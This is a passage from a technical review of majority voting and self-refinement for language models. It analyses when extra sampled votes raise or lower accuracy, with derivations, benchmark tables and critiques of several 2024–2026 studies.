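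*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves a bound that covers all the rivals at once. The proof adds up the chances that each rival ties or overtakes the modal answer, and limits each chance with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of random draws strays from its average. With *A* possible answers, the vote misses the modal answer with probability at most (*A* − 1)*e*^(−*N*δ²/2). This bound is conservative. With 100 samples and four rivals at 15% each, it is 18%, while the true probability of a miss is about 0.1%.

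Bay and Yearick suggest a quicker guide, the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. They expect the vote to stabilise after a number of samples of that order, but this can be far too few. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and four rivals have 15% each, the effective number is 4, but a vote over five samples returns the right answer only 55% of the time. The measure also doesn't show when a contest is close. Two answers at 51% and 49% have an effective number of about 2, but separating them takes thousands of samples.

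In a test set, some questions have a clear leading answer, and their votes settle within a few samples. Close votes take much longer to settle, but there are usually few of them, so the accuracy curve looks flat long before every vote has settled.

### What temperature and varied prompts can change

The ceiling depends on the model, prompt and sampling setup. Changing the temperature, for example, changes the probability of every chain of thought, which can change the most common answer.

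*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how temperature affects majority voting on GSM8K and MATH. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the accuracy at which the vote levelled off tended to rise and was often highest near a temperature of 1. The vote also needed more samples to level off. With few samples, a lower temperature worked better because it concentrated the votes sooner.

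The temperature can also be adjusted for each question, by lowering it when the top two answers are close and raising it when one is well ahead. With 40 samples on MATH, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 36.5% to 38.7%, averaged across ten starting temperatures. Compared with the best fixed temperature, the gain was only from 40.8% to 41.0%, so the adjustment mainly helps when the starting temperature is poorly chosen.

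Varying the prompt is less promising. Wang and colleagues tried it with LaMDA-137B, another Google model, which scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one answer. They shuffled the worked examples in the prompt into 40 different orders and took a majority vote over the top-scoring response for each. Accuracy rose to 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for a vote over 40 random samples from a single prompt. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains why variety helps a perfect checker more than a vote. A perfect checker benefits from any new route to the right answer, however rare, but a vote benefits only if the right answer becomes the most common one. More variety can even make a right answer that was leading lose the vote.

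Some labelled data makes it possible to choose variations that help. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, made 1,000 variants of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by adding fixed random amounts to its token scores, tested them on a small set of questions with known answers, and took a vote of the best 50. This vote scored 81.3% on MATH-500, against 77.7% for an ordinary vote of 50 samples and 63.3% for a single answer at temperature 0. On GSM8K the corresponding scores were 91.9%, 89.4% and 87.5%.

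### The original results

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. Majority voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The previous best result, 55%, came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a second model of the same size that checked its answers. Voting needed no training and no labels beyond the few worked examples in the prompt.

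| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote of 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The two strongest models gained the most percentage points. UL2-20B was usually wrong in ways that voting couldn't fix, whereas the stronger models gave the right answer often but not always on many questions. Gains were smaller on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems where PaLM-540B had little room to improve (94.7% to 99.3%), and on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where wrong answers could spread across only a few options (79.0% to 80.7%).

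The "one answer" in this table is the response at temperature 0, which can be more accurate than a random sample. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% at temperature 0 but only 19.7% with one random sample. The first few votes partly make up for that loss. Most of the gain came from the early samples, and Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10.

They also found that the winning answer was more often right when it had a larger share of the votes, so that share was a useful sign of confidence. A system can use it to stop early on easy questions, as the section on deciding how many calls to make discusses.

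### Right answers that the vote misses

Bay and Yearick measured how far voting falls short of coverage, using samples that other groups had released. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 77% of questions correctly with one sample. With 10,000 samples per question, its coverage was 100%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. For about one question in eight, the model could produce the right answer but gave one particular wrong answer more often. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had 100% coverage and 97% voting accuracy.

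The gap is much wider for a small model on harder problems. With 256 samples per problem on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had 88% coverage but 45% accuracy by majority vote. Voting accuracy had levelled off by about 64 samples. The vote chose a wrong answer on 43% of problems even though at least one sample was correct, and on the remaining 12% no sample was correct.

Even so, voting was much more accurate than a single sample, which was right about 27% of the time. The model gave the right answer more than half of the probability on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but where its wrong answers varied enough that the right answer was still the most common. A rule that required an absolute majority would not have chosen the right answer on those problems.

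A better checker could recover some of the remaining 43. Weighting the votes might also help, for example by counting a response more when the model assigned high probability to its tokens, but the evidence for this is weak. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues got 74.1% with length-adjusted probability weights and 74.4% without weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of comparisons, and weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

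Larger samples leave more room for filtering, but the results are still mixed. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, drew 512 samples per question from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and kept only the 10% in which the model was most confident towards the end of its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on the 2025 HMMT, a harder student competition.

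### How much is left for strong models

Majority voting can add little accuracy on tests that leading models have nearly solved, and studies of these small gains often use too few questions to measure them reliably.

Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.4 points higher with 20 samples than with one on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On MATH-500, its accuracy peaked at around 10 samples and dipped slightly after 15. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

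Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful for such models and that extra samples add noise. The first conclusion is reasonable, since 15 samples use about 15 times as many tokens to gain at most eight questions out of 500. The second is much less certain. Loo ran Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so a change of 0.4 points is a single question. The final answer also came from another model that read all the responses, and it may handle 20 long responses less well than ten. In a plain vote, more samples make the result more reliable on every question where the model's most likely answer is right. They can still lower accuracy on the other questions, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found for small models on hard science questions (see the next section).

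In a larger test, reported in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) ran eight reasoning models five times each on 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. The last column shows a separate single run on the same questions.

| Model | First of five answers | Vote of five | Separate single run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
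| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 56.7% |

With majority voting, the five strongest models gained 0.7 to 1.7 points over the first answer, but four of them gained 0.2 points or less over the separate run. Their true gain probably lies in between, and a study with only one baseline run could easily have overstated it. The two small models gained 4 to 6 points over either baseline.

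Ku attributes the small gains to the strong models' consistency: they gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 95% of questions, and usually repeated their mistakes too. That explanation can't be complete for GPT-5, because its first answer was wrong on 28 questions and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong.

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes errors repeat by running the same open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match for both models on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. When wrong answers match more often, it is harder for a right answer with a small share of the votes to win.

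But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer errors for voting to correct. Going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 added an average of 1.1 points for the study's four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample.

Voting can therefore still be worth a good deal on tests that are hard for the model. Fu and colleagues compared the average single sample with a vote of 512:

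| Model | Test | One sample | Vote of 512 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% |

These gains take a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues report that raising the smaller Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra samples per question and 100 million extra tokens. That is about four more correct answers on a 30-question exam, and much smaller votes would have achieved part of this gain. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) shows how slowly accuracy can rise once a vote is large. In one of its comparisons, increasing the token budget from 250,000 to 5 million raised the accuracy of plain voting from 50.8% to 56.9% on AIME 2025 and from 41.3% to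 45.8% on the February 2026 HMMT. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, the same twentyfold increase raised accuracy only from 13.7% to 14.2%.

### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

A model may settle on an answer at once and then write a plausible derivation, so a right answer doesn't show that the written reasoning produced it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested four models from late 2025 on 100 GSM8K questions to see whether voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy.

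Mehta measured faithfulness by asking each question again and allowing only a number in reply. A response scored 0 if this quick answer matched the one reached by reasoning, since the reasoning had apparently made no difference, and 1 if the two differed. The table gives accuracy and the average faithfulness score for each number of samples.

| Model | Accuracy, *N* = 1 / 5 / 20 | Faithfulness, *N* = 1 / 5 / 20 |
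|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.27 / 0.89 / 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.22 |

Mehta's conclusion that the effect depends on the model is stronger than the data support. In Mehta's account, voting made GPT-5.2 more accurate without making it more faithful, while Claude Opus 4.5 became more faithful but less accurate because it "overthinks" easy questions. With 100 questions, most of the accuracy figures have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points. Of the eight comparisons against a single sample, only GPT-5.2's rise to 90% was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), and that is weak evidence when eight were tested.

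The accuracy figures also look wrong. No number of right answers out of 100 gives 74.3%, so some of Claude's responses must be missing or counted differently. Scores of 78% are surprisingly low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a test that leading models had nearly solved by 2024. Mehta cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in the text if he found no clearly marked answer. A response cut off halfway through a calculation would count as wrong.

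A more basic problem is that the faithfulness scores should be the same for every *N*, apart from chance. They are averages over individual responses, which all come from the same prompt at the same temperature, and voting happens only after those responses are written. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is far too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the runs. One possible cause is cut-off responses, because a number from the middle of a calculation would usually differ from the quick answer and so count as faithful.

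The measure is also a poor guide to faithfulness on easy questions. A model scores 0 if it can do a sum immediately but also works through it faithfully, and 1 if its reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one. A vote could still favour faithful responses if they agreed with each other more often than unfaithful ones. Testing that would require comparing the responses that gave the winning answer with the rest, but Mehta's averages combine all responses.

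## When more votes lower accuracy

A large vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. Extra votes therefore eventually lower accuracy on any question where the model is sometimes right but more often gives a particular wrong answer. Most tests mix such questions with ones that voting fixes, so average accuracy depends on which effect is larger, and it can rise over the first few votes and then fall.

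### What two extra votes change

The arithmetic is simplest for a question with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Let *p* be the chance that one sample is right, and suppose the system has collected 2*n* − 1 votes. This is an odd number, so one answer is ahead. One more vote doesn't change accuracy on average. It can turn a one-vote lead into a tie, but breaking the tie with a coin toss corrects a wrong majority as often as it overturns a right one.

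Two extra votes change the winner only if the lead is a single vote and both new votes go to the answer that is behind. This can happen in two ways:

- The right answer leads by *n* votes to *n* − 1, and both new votes are wrong. The probability is C(2*n* − 1, *n*) · *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − *p*)², where C(2*n* − 1, *n*) is the number of ways to choose which *n* votes went to the leader.
- The wrong answer leads by *n* votes to *n* − 1, and both new votes are right. The probability is C(2*n* − 1, *n*) · *p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ · *p*².

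Subtracting the first probability from the second gives the change in accuracy:

$$\binom{2n-1}{n}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^n\,(2p-1)$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on 2*p* − 1. Every extra pair of votes raises accuracy if *p* is above 0.5 and lowers it if *p* is below 0.5. The Marquis de Condorcet published the same result for juries in 1785, showing that a jury of one is best if each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

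By the same formula, once *n* is large, each added pair of votes changes accuracy by about 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as much as the pair before it, a factor of 0.51 at *p* = 0.85 and 0.96 at *p* = 0.4. Nearly all the gain in accuracy therefore comes early on questions the model usually gets right, while accuracy keeps falling over many more votes on questions it gets wrong slightly more often than right.

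When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over a few samples can improve accuracy even if a vote over many samples would get the question wrong. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of giving the right answer, a 42% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, and an 18% chance of giving some other wrong answer that no other sample repeats. A vote over three samples is right 42.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample, but a vote over a very large number of samples is almost never right.

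### A test that peaks at five votes

On a test of two-answer questions, a model's chance *p* of answering correctly in one call might be 0.85 on 60% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest.

| Votes | Accuracy where *p* = 0.85 | Accuracy where *p* = 0.4 | Whole test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
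| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 60.8% |

Going from three votes to five gains 2.0 points of overall accuracy on the easier questions and loses 1.4 on the harder ones. Going from five to seven gains 0.9 and loses 1.1. By 21 votes, accuracy is back to that of a single sample, and with more votes it falls towards 60%, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Still, any odd number of votes from three to nine comes within a point of the best result.

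Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise. If the model has *p* = 0.65 on 40% of the questions and *p* = 0.1 on the rest, accuracy falls from 32.0% with one vote to 30.4% with three. It then rises to 31.1% with five and 32.2% with seven, and approaches 40% with more votes. Most of the loss on the harder questions comes early, because the model has little accuracy to lose on them, while accuracy on the easier ones keeps improving. Someone who tried only three votes on this test would wrongly conclude that voting doesn't work.

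### The formula for the best number of votes

Let α be the share of easier questions, with *p*₁ above 0.5, and let the others have *p*₂ below 0.5. By the formula above, the gain from one more pair of votes divided by the loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\cdot\Bigl(\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{p_2(1-p_2)}\Bigr)^n$$

In the first example this ratio is 2.8 for the first extra pair, 1.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third, so the third pair does more harm than good. Setting the ratio to 1 and solving for 2*n* gives the formula that Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived for the best number of votes:

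$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

For the example, the formula gives 5.2, and the nearest odd number, 5, is the exact optimum. The formula locates a peak only if the first extra pair of votes raises accuracy and *p*₁ + *p*₂ is above 1, meaning the model is further above 0.5 on the easier questions than it is below 0.5 on the harder ones. If *p*₁ + *p*₂ is above 1 but the first pair lowers accuracy, accuracy falls from the start and one vote is best. If *p*₁ + *p*₂ is below 1, accuracy rises throughout when the first pair raises it, and falls and then rises when the first pair lowers it.

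The paper's theorem for sorting tests into these cases has the wrong inequalities, both in the 2024 preprint and in the version Chen and colleagues published at NeurIPS. As printed, it implies that accuracy in the example above rises with every extra vote, but in the paper's own simulation of the same mixture, accuracy peaks at five votes. The mistake is in the proof, which treats *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) as larger than *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) when *p*₁ + *p*₂ is above 1. It is smaller, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as *p* moves away from 0.5. The formula for *N*\* is correct, but the paper gives the wrong condition for it.

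A developer who uses the formula needs estimates of α, *p*₁ and *p*₂, which require questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues estimated all three from 100 simulated questions for each of 15 mixtures, and the formula matched the best observed number of votes every time. The best number ranged from 1 to 30. With 60% easier questions and *p*₂ = 0.4, it was 5 when *p*₁ was 0.85 and 30 when *p*₁ was 0.65.

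### The GPT-3.5 experiments

Real tests have more than two levels of difficulty and often more than two possible answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether accuracy still rises and falls under these conditions. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already being superseded, multiple-choice questions from four sets: high-school physics, common misconceptions, GPQA Diamond, and AVeriTeC, which has 500 claims to fact-check. They collected 400 answers per question at a temperature of 0.1, drew votes of different sizes from them, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

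On AVeriTeC and the physics questions, accuracy first rose and then fell as votes were added. Two AVeriTeC claims illustrate why. One was that all US ballots arriving after election day would be thrown out. GPT-3.5 chose the right label for it 34% of the time and "not enough evidence" 56% of the time, so a large vote would nearly always get it wrong. The other was about renewable energy in Iowa. GPT-3.5 was right 67% of the time, so a large vote would nearly always get it right. In the physics set, the model's most common answer was wrong on 47% of the questions.

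Having GPT-3.5 review its own answers and counting only those it judged correct didn't reliably prevent the decline. Accuracy on AVeriTeC still rose and then fell. On the physics questions it fell and then rose, and on the misconceptions the best filtered vote was less accurate than the best plain vote. Filtering can make a wrong answer the most common one among those counted.

For each question, Chen and colleagues also fitted a curve in which the chance that voting gives the right answer approaches 1 or 0 roughly exponentially as votes are added. Curves fitted at a few vote counts up to 100 predicted average accuracy at other counts well, though better for plain votes than for filtered ones. The experiments show that adding votes can lower average accuracy on real questions with a real model. They provide little evidence of how often this happens with current models, which are right far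 more often than GPT-3.5 was.

### Sixty-four votes on GPQA Diamond

An average can also hide lower accuracy on individual questions. Utkarsh Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) counts the questions that voting harms, meaning those where a vote of 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample. Two small open models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions about 64 times at a temperature of 0.7.

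Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses, publicly recorded the predictions and pass marks, and then tested them on the other 151. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents a researcher from adjusting a prediction to fit the result. The main prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions. It did so on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The table gives the results for all 198 questions.

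| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions harmed | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 49.5–63.6% | 59.1–71.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, if the gains on the remaining questions are large enough. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on each of six questions and 70% of the time on each of four others. With one sample per question, its average accuracy is 34%. A vote over a very large number of samples gets the six wrong and the four right, for 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 10 points on each of the six questions and raises it by 30 points on each of the other four.

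The count of harmed questions therefore overstates the harm from voting. A single call on one of the six questions already has a 90% chance of being wrong. The count is also close to what the models' low accuracy would suggest. The 64-sample vote was wrong on 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama, and nearly every question whose most common answer is wrong counts as harmed, unless the model never gives the right answer. For someone who wants as many right answers as possible, average accuracy matters more than the count of harmed questions.

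But Qwen's average is also weak evidence for voting. On the 151 test questions, its accuracy was 31.8% with both one sample and 64 votes. All of its average gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier, and where accuracy rose from about 42% to 53%. Llama's accuracy on the 151 test questions rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, though its single-sample accuracy was no better than guessing among four options.

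Harm was most common in chemistry, at 66.7% of questions for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama. The rates were 50.0% and 67.4% in physics, and 36.8% and 42.1% in biology, though biology had only 19 questions.

### Can a cheap signal pick the questions worth voting on?

If a system knew which questions voting would harm, it could use a single sample for those and vote on the rest. To calculate the possible gain, Bahuguna used the correct answers to choose the best of seven vote sizes, from 1 to 64, for each question. Accuracy rose to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because the same samples were used to choose the vote size and to measure its accuracy. A more realistic gain over one sample is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, still much more than voting on every question achieved.

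The first rule, based on agreement, drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, about 0.1 points below always taking 64 votes. The rule used 37% and 29% fewer samples, respectively, but did not identify any questions where voting should be avoided. Bahuguna tried 22 combinations of sample size and threshold, and none was meaningfully better than a fixed vote of 64.

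This rule's design guarantees part of that failure. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer, and when they don't, the rule uses that vote anyway. It never returns a single random sample, which is what the best possible rule does on many of the harmed questions. For Qwen, the rule captured 0.8% of the gain available from choosing correctly between one sample and a vote of 64, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −89% to 68%.

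Better evidence against agreement comes from how often the winning answer was right at each level of it:

| Share of samples giving the winning answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement helped somewhat for Qwen but not for Llama. Bahuguna does not settle why, but two explanations are plausible. Althoubi points out that no signal from a model's own output can separate knowledge from a lucky guess. If a model either knows the answer or settles on one of the four options at random, Qwen's accuracy of 34.2% means that about 64% of its right answers were lucky, compared with about 89% for Llama.

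Models may also favour an option because of its position. All the samples for a question listed the options in the same order, so a preference for one position would look like agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this by shuffling the options. Althoubi reports that majority accuracy in that test fell from 50% to 29%.

The second rule used entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token, instead of agreement. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. The rule drew four samples, returned their most common answer if average entropy was below a threshold, and otherwise took 64 votes. On the 151 test questions, it scored 31.8% for Qwen, the same as one sample or 64 votes. For Llama it scored 30.5%, the same as 64 votes, even though Bahuguna had chosen the threshold on those same questions.

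This rule measured how predictable the prose around the answer was, rather than the answer itself. Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, of which only one was the answer, so including that token barely changed the average entropy (0.2350 with it and 0.2354 without it).

Bahuguna therefore measured Qwen's confidence at the answer token, by comparing the probability of the letter it wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna had pre-registered this test too, and ran it once on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

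Across the whole test, this confidence carries some information about correctness, since odds above about 22,000 to one occurred in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. Within a single question, however, right samples were no more likely than wrong ones to pass that mark (a difference of −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.0 to 2.2), so it doesn't help in choosing among conflicting answers. The model's reasoning has probably already fixed the choice by the time it writes the letter. Bahuguna didn't build a selection rule from this signal, so a more complicated rule might still work.

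Whether the signal counts for or against an answer can also depend on the model's settings. Althoubi combined six signals to predict which of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. In that combination, a higher probability at the answer token counted for an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on.

Checking an earlier part of the response seems more promising. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cut off a chain of thought partway and had the model finish it again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model was more likely to repeat its original answer if that answer was right. This uses extra tokens, but it gives some information about which of a question's samples to trust.

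### What Bahuguna withdrew

Bahuguna has kept the rates of harm through three versions of the study but has withdrawn two other claims. In the first version, Bahuguna claimed that both selection rules failed because confidence didn't indicate correctness on these problems. The second version dropped this explanation because the entropy rule had barely measured confidence in the answer and because the answer-token signal did carry some information across questions.

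The second version also tested a method, based on work by Chen and colleagues, for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. It reported that this method beat a simpler one with four and eight samples per question but not with 16. No results file or random seed survived, so Bahuguna reran the comparison with 20 seeds and required each finding to hold in at least 16 of them. The three findings held in 8, 14 and 14 seeds, so the third version marks them all as unsupported.

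A planned repeat of the answer-token test on another model also produced no result. About 29% of the responses hit the length limit, and scoring only the rest would have favoured questions with short answers. Bahuguna couldn't afford a limit high enough to fix this.

### From small models to frontier models

Other studies of small models show the same pattern. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions into five groups by difficulty and found that voting helped on easy questions but was neutral or harmful on hard ones. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) compared a vote over five sampled answers with the single answer at temperature 0, using very small models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight comparisons but lowered it by 3 points in the other, which tested a 4-bit quantized Qwen-0.5B on MATH-500.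 Some of that loss may come from random sampling, which can be less accurate than temperature 0.

Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models through a paid online service but got no usable results, because one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. Althoubi avoided this problem by running open models directly, and counted the questions on which fewer than half of eight samples were right. Voting can do lasting harm only on these questions, although it helps on some of them. On GPQA Diamond, turning reasoning on reduced the share of such questions from 47.0% to 33.9% for Qwen3-8B. Across two models and five benchmarks, the average share fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

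Reasoning also made wrong answers more alike, and Althoubi uses this to explain why agreement failed in Bahuguna's study. That can't be the full explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models had reasoning training. Agreement was also a much better sign of a right answer on a test that suited the models. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one in 92% to 96% of comparisons, with reasoning on or off.

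A larger model's samples can still agree on a wrong answer. On GPQA, Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is approximate because students on a graduate course ran the tests separately and didn't record the exact model version.

The best evidence on frontier models comes from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions. It changed each question in up to ten ways, for example by rephrasing it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and measured how consistent the answers were. The models were right about 91% of the time. Of their errors, 60% came with a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

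Consistency was still informative, because most right answers were also consistent. By the study's counts, 5.8% of high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of low-consistency answers. Asking a second model would help less than if the two models' errors were independent, because they shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as independence would predict.

This study shows that frontier models repeat many of their mistakes, and Bahuguna cites it as a sign that agreement fails for them as well. But it didn't measure votes among repeated samples, so it doesn't show that voting lowers their accuracy. Voting lowers accuracy only when the right answer appears in some samples but loses the vote. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, voting makes no difference.

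A large vote can lower accuracy on a question only if fewer than half of the samples for that question are right, which means more than half are wrong. The share of such questions is therefore at most twice the model's single-sample error rate across all questions. If a model is right 95% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on at most 10% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's samples are wrong, so the bound sets no limit there.

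There is little direct evidence that more votes lower the accuracy of frontier models, since the drop Mehta reports for Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance. In Ku's law school test, voting corrected 13 of Claude Opus 4's first answers and replaced 4 correct ones with wrong ones. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 Distill, it corrected 98 and replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

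## Self-refinement: how accuracy changes from round to round

Voting can only choose among answers the model has already written, whereas self-refinement rewrites them. A rewrite can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, and accuracy rises or falls depending on which happens more often.

### The Self-Refine loop

The best-known version comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*. One model does all the work, using three prompts.

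1. **Draft.** The first prompt contains the task and a few examples of inputs with good outputs. The model writes a first output.
2. **Feedback.** The second prompt contains the task, the latest output, and examples of outputs with feedback on them. The examples teach the model to point to a specific fault and propose a specific change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* in a loop, useful feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 would replace it.
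3. **Stopping test.** The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the feedback includes a stop signal, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds.
4. **Rewrite.** The third prompt contains the task, every earlier output with its feedback, and examples of outputs improved in response to feedback. The model writes a new output, and the loop returns to step 2.

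The loop returns the last output, so an improvement in round two is lost if round three undoes it.

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time. Each cell gives the score without refinement, then with it.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
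| Making code faster | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |
| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words in a text | 28.0 / 37.0 | 44.0 / 67.0 | 15.0 / 45.0 |

The gains are large everywhere except in mathematics, but the scores measure different things. The dialogue scores are the percentages of head-to-head comparisons won by the original and refined replies, and they add up to 100. GPT-4's 49-point gain therefore means that judges preferred the refined reply about three times out of four, which doesn't show how many of the original replies were bad. The word-inclusion task has a more objective score, and it suits revision well because a missing word is easy to spot and add.

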